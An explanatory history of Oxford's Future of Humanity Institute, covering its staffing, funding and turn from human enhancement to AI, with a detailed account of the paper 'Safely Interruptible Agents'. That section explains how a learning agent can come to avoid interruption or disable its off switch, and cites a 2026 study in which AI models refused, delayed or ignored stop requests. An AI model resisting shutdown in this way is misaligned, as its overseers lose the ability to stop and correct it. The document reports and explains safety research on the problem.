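The first figure comes from a passage in the 2008–2010 report that Sotala quoted. Rebecca Roache, a research fellow, had been on maternity leave for a year, and Eric Mandelbaum, chosen from over 170 applicants, had arrived only two months earlier. That left only Bostrom and Sandberg for about ten months, which roughly matches FHI's "half of the two-year period". FHI mentioned this to show how much it had done with so few people. The point is fair, though its associates were also writing papers.

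On a roughly consistent count, FHI grew by half in under three years, from 16 people in April 2014 (12 paid staff and 4 associates) to 24 at the end of 2016, while its budget rose by about 40 per cent. FHI reported growing by a third in 2016, which implies about 18 people at the end of 2015. The figure of 24 includes associates and support staff, so comparing it with the initial figure of 2 overstates the growth.

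The staff changes listed in the Annual Review account for most of the growth in 2016. FHI hired Piers Millett, Miles Brundage, Jan Leike, Carrick Flynn, Kathryn Mecrow, MacAskill and Greaves. Three other people left. Leike moved to DeepMind but stayed on as an associate, so he would still count. The net gain was therefore four people, while growth of a third would require about six. New associates or temporary staff may make up the difference.

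Adding staff did not always produce as much work as FHI told funders to expect. Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that a typical researcher produced about four papers a year as sole or main author. At that rate, the nine paid researchers FHI had in April 2014 would have produced about 36 papers that year, but FHI reported only "over 20" publications and policy reports. Some researchers may have been busy with longer projects or policy work, but an average of four papers a year looks optimistic.

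Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected that if FHI suddenly received about £2m, finding good people would become more of a problem than paying them. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3m, and FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. But much of the grant went unspent, which Sandberg blames on the Faculty of Philosophy's limited capacity for hiring and its later hiring freezes. An FHI administrator had invented a unit for this sort of difficulty, the "Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it.

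## How AI became the main subject

In 2010 FHI's reports were mostly about human enhancement, and by 2016 they were mostly about AI. The institute's work did shift toward AI, but the shift began earlier than the reports suggest, and AI never became its only subject.

FHI listed three events in its report for 2008–2010. According to Sotala, they were a workshop on cognitive enhancement, a symposium on the ethics and policy of cognitive enhancement, and a meeting on governance called *Uncertainty, Lags and Nonlinearity*. FHI's most cited paper of the period was also about cognitive enhancement. In its notice on 2014, FHI named only one highlight, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI far more capable than humans. The seven-page review of 2016 has no section on human enhancement. AI safety and AI strategy fill most of its first three pages, ahead of biotechnology and macrostrategy.

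The early report probably exaggerates the contrast. Its list of events leaves out FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where AI was one of the topics, perhaps because it took place before the period the report covers. FHI also seems to have finished the report a few months before its first conference on AI.

### A chapter that got out of hand

FHI's interest in AI predated these reports. In a paper written in 1997, Bostrom predicted that computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI sometime between 2004 and 2024. Sandberg writes that FHI's members had discussed existential risk from AI for many years and that it was among the risks that worried them most, but it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research".

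AI became FHI's main subject more or less by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI kept growing because the risks from superintelligent systems, especially ones that could improve themselves, were a much bigger subject than he had expected. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts, and its members wrote papers on questions that came up. The chapter became a book of its own, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014.

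FHI circulated an early manuscript at its Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind was one of the speakers. Sandberg dates the institute's turn towards AI to this conference, though cognitive enhancement, the old subject, was still among the topics according to Timelines Wiki. FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong in September 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. It held a second conference in December 2012, alongside an established conference on artificial general intelligence. In September 2013 it hosted one on the philosophy and theory of AI, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as keynote speaker.

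Meanwhile, FHI was working less on enhancement. Sandberg says this was because it had come to think that enhancement would matter less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophic risks, and because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions, which left less for a small institute to add. He continued to work on the ethics of neuroscience himself.

### FHI's stated goals

The appendix to Sandberg's history collects the goals that FHI posted on its website over the years, and none of them mentions AI. In October 2005 FHI planned to study how technology might "change human beings and transform the human condition", which fits enhancement well. The 2007 version still referred to the human condition but not to changing human beings. By October 2008 FHI promised only to apply "excellent scholarship" to big questions about humanity.

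The long-term future became more prominent later. In 2011 FHI said it wanted to clarify "the choices that will shape humanity's long-term future". In 2016 it said it would work where it could do the most good, on questions that were critically important, unduly neglected, and open to at least some useful new insight.

The wording therefore matches the decline of enhancement more closely than the rise of AI. By October 2008, before Bostrom started his book, FHI had dropped the phrases that best suited enhancement. This is only mild evidence that it was already losing interest in enhancement, because the 2008 statement would suit almost any research in the humanities. The 2016 criteria are more informative. FHI saw AI as a means of improving the long-term future, so in principle it could have dropped the subject if a more pressing one had emerged.

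### Why a robot might avoid its off switch

FHI's best-known AI safety paper of 2016 was *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which Armstrong wrote with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. It deals with reinforcement learning, in which a system (an "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Carrying is more important, so the robot should learn to go outside. But it often rains, and half the time a person has to shut the robot down and bring it back in, and it earns nothing. An attempt to carry a box is then worth at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable the off switch.

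Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's training data can bias what it learns in other ways. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a compensatory reward for each interruption. In the 2016 paper, he and Orseau instead had the operator's interruption signal temporarily replace the agent's "policy" (its way of choosing actions) with another one, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. The agent should then learn as if it had chosen those actions itself and nobody would ever interrupt it again.

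The probability that the agent takes action *a* is then:

θ × I × (probability of *a* under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (probability of *a* under its own policy)

The value of I depends on the situation and is between 0 and 1. It is 1 if, for example, the operator has pressed the button and the designers want the agent to obey. θ limits how often the override takes effect. If I is 1 and θ is 0.9, the agent obeys the button nine times in ten. An agent that people always interrupt in the same place may never explore enough to learn the task, so Orseau and Armstrong let θ start below 1 and rise towards it.

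Their definition of safety concerns an agent that has been learning with interruptions for a long time and will never be interrupted again. The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy would earn as much from that point on as the best possible policy, or if the difference shrinks to zero over time. In a weaker version, only the average difference has to shrink to zero.

### What Orseau and Armstrong proved

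An agent that simply maximizes its reward given the interruptions fails this test, as a small example in the paper shows. The agent can earn 0.9 at every step in a place where nobody interrupts it. It can also earn 1 at every step, but only by passing through a place where the operator may force it to take an action worth nothing. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first option is worth 1.8 in total and the second is worth 2 without interruptions. Once interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second option is worth less than 1.75, so the agent switches to the first and avoids the place where the operator can interrupt it.

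Whether a real learning method has this problem depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. After each step, they revise the entry for the action just taken, using the reward plus the estimated value of what comes next.

- **Q-learning** uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next. A forced action does not distort the estimate, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible.
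- **Sarsa** uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. If an operator forces that action, Sarsa counts it against the situation that led to it and learns to avoid such situations.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. When the modified version updates its table, it uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. Both proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and keeps trying every action.

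Orseau and Armstrong also considered an ideal agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They showed that even this agent can meet the weaker definition of safety. Bostrom and others had worried that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down because it would expect to lose reward, but the result means that great intelligence does not by itself make an agent resist interruption.

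This result is good but narrow. It assumes that the designers have given the agent the right rewards, which is a hard problem in its own right. The override also becomes reliable very slowly. In the proof for the ideal agent, θ is 1 − 1/log(t + 1) after t steps, so with natural logarithms it takes about 22,000 steps to reach 90 per cent and about 485 million to reach 95 per cent. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster, and whether all learning methods could be made safe. They were unsure about policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly without a table of values.

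The definition also gives an agent no reason to keep its off switch working. Because the agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it, it has no reason either to break the switch or to protect it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on goals that accept correction, notes that Orseau and Armstrong tried to define a correctable policy rather than a correctable reward function. The practical problem remains unsolved. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues sent stop requests to seven current AI models in the middle of recorded tasks, and every model sometimes refused, delayed or carried on working.

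When FHI announced the paper, it also gave a more everyday example, a Mars rover being trained on Earth. Engineers can switch the rover off and put it back whenever it leaves the test area, but nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to rely on these interventions.

### The rest of the safety work

The paper came out of a regular collaboration with DeepMind. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, researchers from the two groups met every week and held monthly seminars that alternated between Oxford and London. Jan Leike and two researchers from MIRI solved a long-standing problem in game theory about how agents can learn to predict each other when each is also learning. Leike also won a best student paper award at the conference where Armstrong and Orseau presented their work. Owain Evans ran an internship programme and led work on two papers about reinforcement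 learning, one on human oversight and the other on agents that incur a penalty when they observe their rewards.

FHI also hosted ten people from MIRI for a week in May, and the two organisations then ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, attended by more than fifty people from 25 institutions. Sandberg says that FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly because AI practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science. A proof about Q-learning addressed that doubt better than another philosophy paper would have.

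### Openness and the politics of AI

FHI's work on AI strategy was less technical. In April 2016 Bostrom finished *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, which asks whether AI developers should share their work. The question was topical because OpenAI had recently launched with a promise of openness. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that even people in the AI safety community disagreed about openness, and that many feared leaving the power to create advanced AI in a few hands.

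Bostrom distinguished between sharing source code, science, data, safety techniques, and information about what a developer's systems can do and what goals the developer has. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, but thought the long-term effects were complicated and might depend on whose interests count. People alive today may gain a lot if AI arrives sooner. For someone who gives equal weight to all future generations, a delay matters much less than a small change in the risk of losing the future altogether. Openness about safety techniques and goals looked good to him on both views.

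Bostrom's main worry about openness was that it might bring competitors closer together, and that developers racing to be first might accept a higher existential risk to move faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled such a race and found that a winner-takes-all prize could reward haste over caution. But secrecy also has drawbacks. Bostrom noted, for instance, that companies do open research partly to build the skills they need to keep up with others' work. The paper is more useful for separating these considerations than for judging openness overall, and Bostrom called his analysis preliminary.

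FHI had other projects on AI strategy. It reported that Miles Brundage was turning a game-theoretic model of openness into a computer simulation. In December, Bostrom, Carrick Flynn and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, released a working paper on what good policy for superintelligence would have to achieve.

Flynn and Dafoe also set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group to help researchers and political actors find the best strategy for developing AI. It had eleven research members, and its more than thirty volunteers outnumbered the people at FHI. FHI listed no publications from the group in its review, and in 2016 the group mainly showed how many people wanted to work on the subject.

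### Research or money?

Sandberg describes the turn to AI as a result of research, in which Bostrom pursued an argument and the institute followed him. But a remark by Bostrom suggests that money mattered too. In an online discussion in June 2011, he blamed FHI's less relevant work on a lack of unrestricted funds. When someone then asked how much of an unrestricted donation would go to research that people worried about AI would find highly relevant, he answered "a high fraction".

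On this account FHI already wanted to study AI and was waiting until it could afford to. The dates allow a rough test.

| Date | Research and hiring | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | | The EU-funded enhancement project ends |
| 2009 | Bostrom begins the book | |
| January 2011 | First AI conference | |
| June 2011 | | Bostrom complains of too little unrestricted money |
| September 2011 | Armstrong joins | The Oxford Martin School's technology programme begins |
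| 2012 | Dewey joins | The School's direct funding ends |
| 2013 | | Amlin begins paying for research on insurance risk |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears | |
| 2015 | | Large AI safety and European grants |
| March 2017 | | Open Philanthropy recommends its first general grant |

The research clearly came first. When Bostrom complained about funding, he had been working on the book for about two years, and the first AI conference had already taken place. In 2010, a year before he joined as a research fellow, Armstrong wrote a technical report for FHI on making AI systems indifferent to certain events. The large unrestricted grant that might have freed FHI from pursuing less relevant projects came only after the 2016 review, when AI was already at the top of the list.

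Some of the new funding drew FHI towards work outside AI. The Amlin project studied what happens when the whole insurance industry relies on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg considered it useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed the work to another Oxford group. AI became more important at FHI during the same years that insurance money covered a good part of its costs.

The technology programme does not fully explain Armstrong's job, although it began in the month he arrived and is the best evidence for the opposing view. It covered technological change in general, and its most famous product was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation. FHI was also paying Armstrong from general funds in late 2012.

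Money helps explain why the change took so long. The early enhancement project paid for work that academics recognised, and Sandberg writes that FHI used it to create a protected space for the questions it cared about. Existential risk from AI had no comparable funder in 2006. Money also explains the scale of the work in 2016, since the 2015 grants paid for a centre on AI strategy. But those grants came after the success of *Superintelligence*, so the book probably attracted the money. Rapid progress in machine learning must also have helped by making the subject seem less remote to funders and researchers.

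### What stayed outside AI

About half of the research in the 2016 review was on subjects other than AI. The Future of Humanity Institute hired its first specialist in biotechnology policy, Piers Millett, who had been acting head of the UN unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. Open Philanthropy paid for the post with a separate grant, so here too a funder's interest helped determine what FHI could do. Three other researchers proposed using liability insurance to handle decisions about "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The insurance would put a price on the risk that a laboratory imposes on everyone else.

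The macrostrategy section covered varied topics. Bostrom, Sandberg and Tom Douglas published a paper on the "unilateralist's curse", which is that when any one of several well-meaning people can take a risky step alone, such as publishing dangerous information, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to go ahead. Owen Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues argued that societies may spend too little on preventing rare disasters compared with smaller, more frequent ones. Other researchers studied the apparent absence of aliens and worked on making materials atom by atom. Toby Ord began preparing a book on existential risk, which came out in 2020 as *The Precipice*.

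Some of this work was closer to AI than its place in the review suggests. For example, FHI listed a December workshop on AI safety and blockchain under macrostrategy. Enhancement had almost disappeared. The closest work may be three papers by Sandberg that bioethics and healthcare ethics journals had accepted, but FHI did not say what the papers were about.

### What became of the plans

FHI planned to make AI strategy "an even stronger focus" in 2017, and it did. It wrote that it was recruiting a leading specialist in international relations from a top US university, but didn't give a name. Dafoe, who fits the description, joined in 2017 and founded the Governance of AI Program, which grew into FHI's largest team.

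FHI also kept smaller promises. It had planned a workshop on "bad actors" and AI for February 2017, and the work on malicious uses of AI led to an influential report in 2018. The updated survey of AI experts that FHI expected to publish in 2017 appeared that May. According to Sandberg, the experts expected human-level AI within a few decades and saw a real chance of extremely bad outcomes, including human extinction.

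FHI's main plan for 2017 had worked, but the governance team it produced left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions. The team became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

The plans for an institute for effective altruism (the attempt to find the most effective ways of doing good) are harder to follow. According to Timelines Wiki, the plan in June 2016 was for a programme on the philosophical foundations of effective altruism, run jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism. By the time of the review, the plan was for William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves to set up a research centre called the "Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism", which would bring together philosophy and economics.

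The most likely successor is Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of Greaves at a joint meeting of the two institutes, which later shared a building. This is weak evidence that one grew out of the other, but the subject and the people fit.
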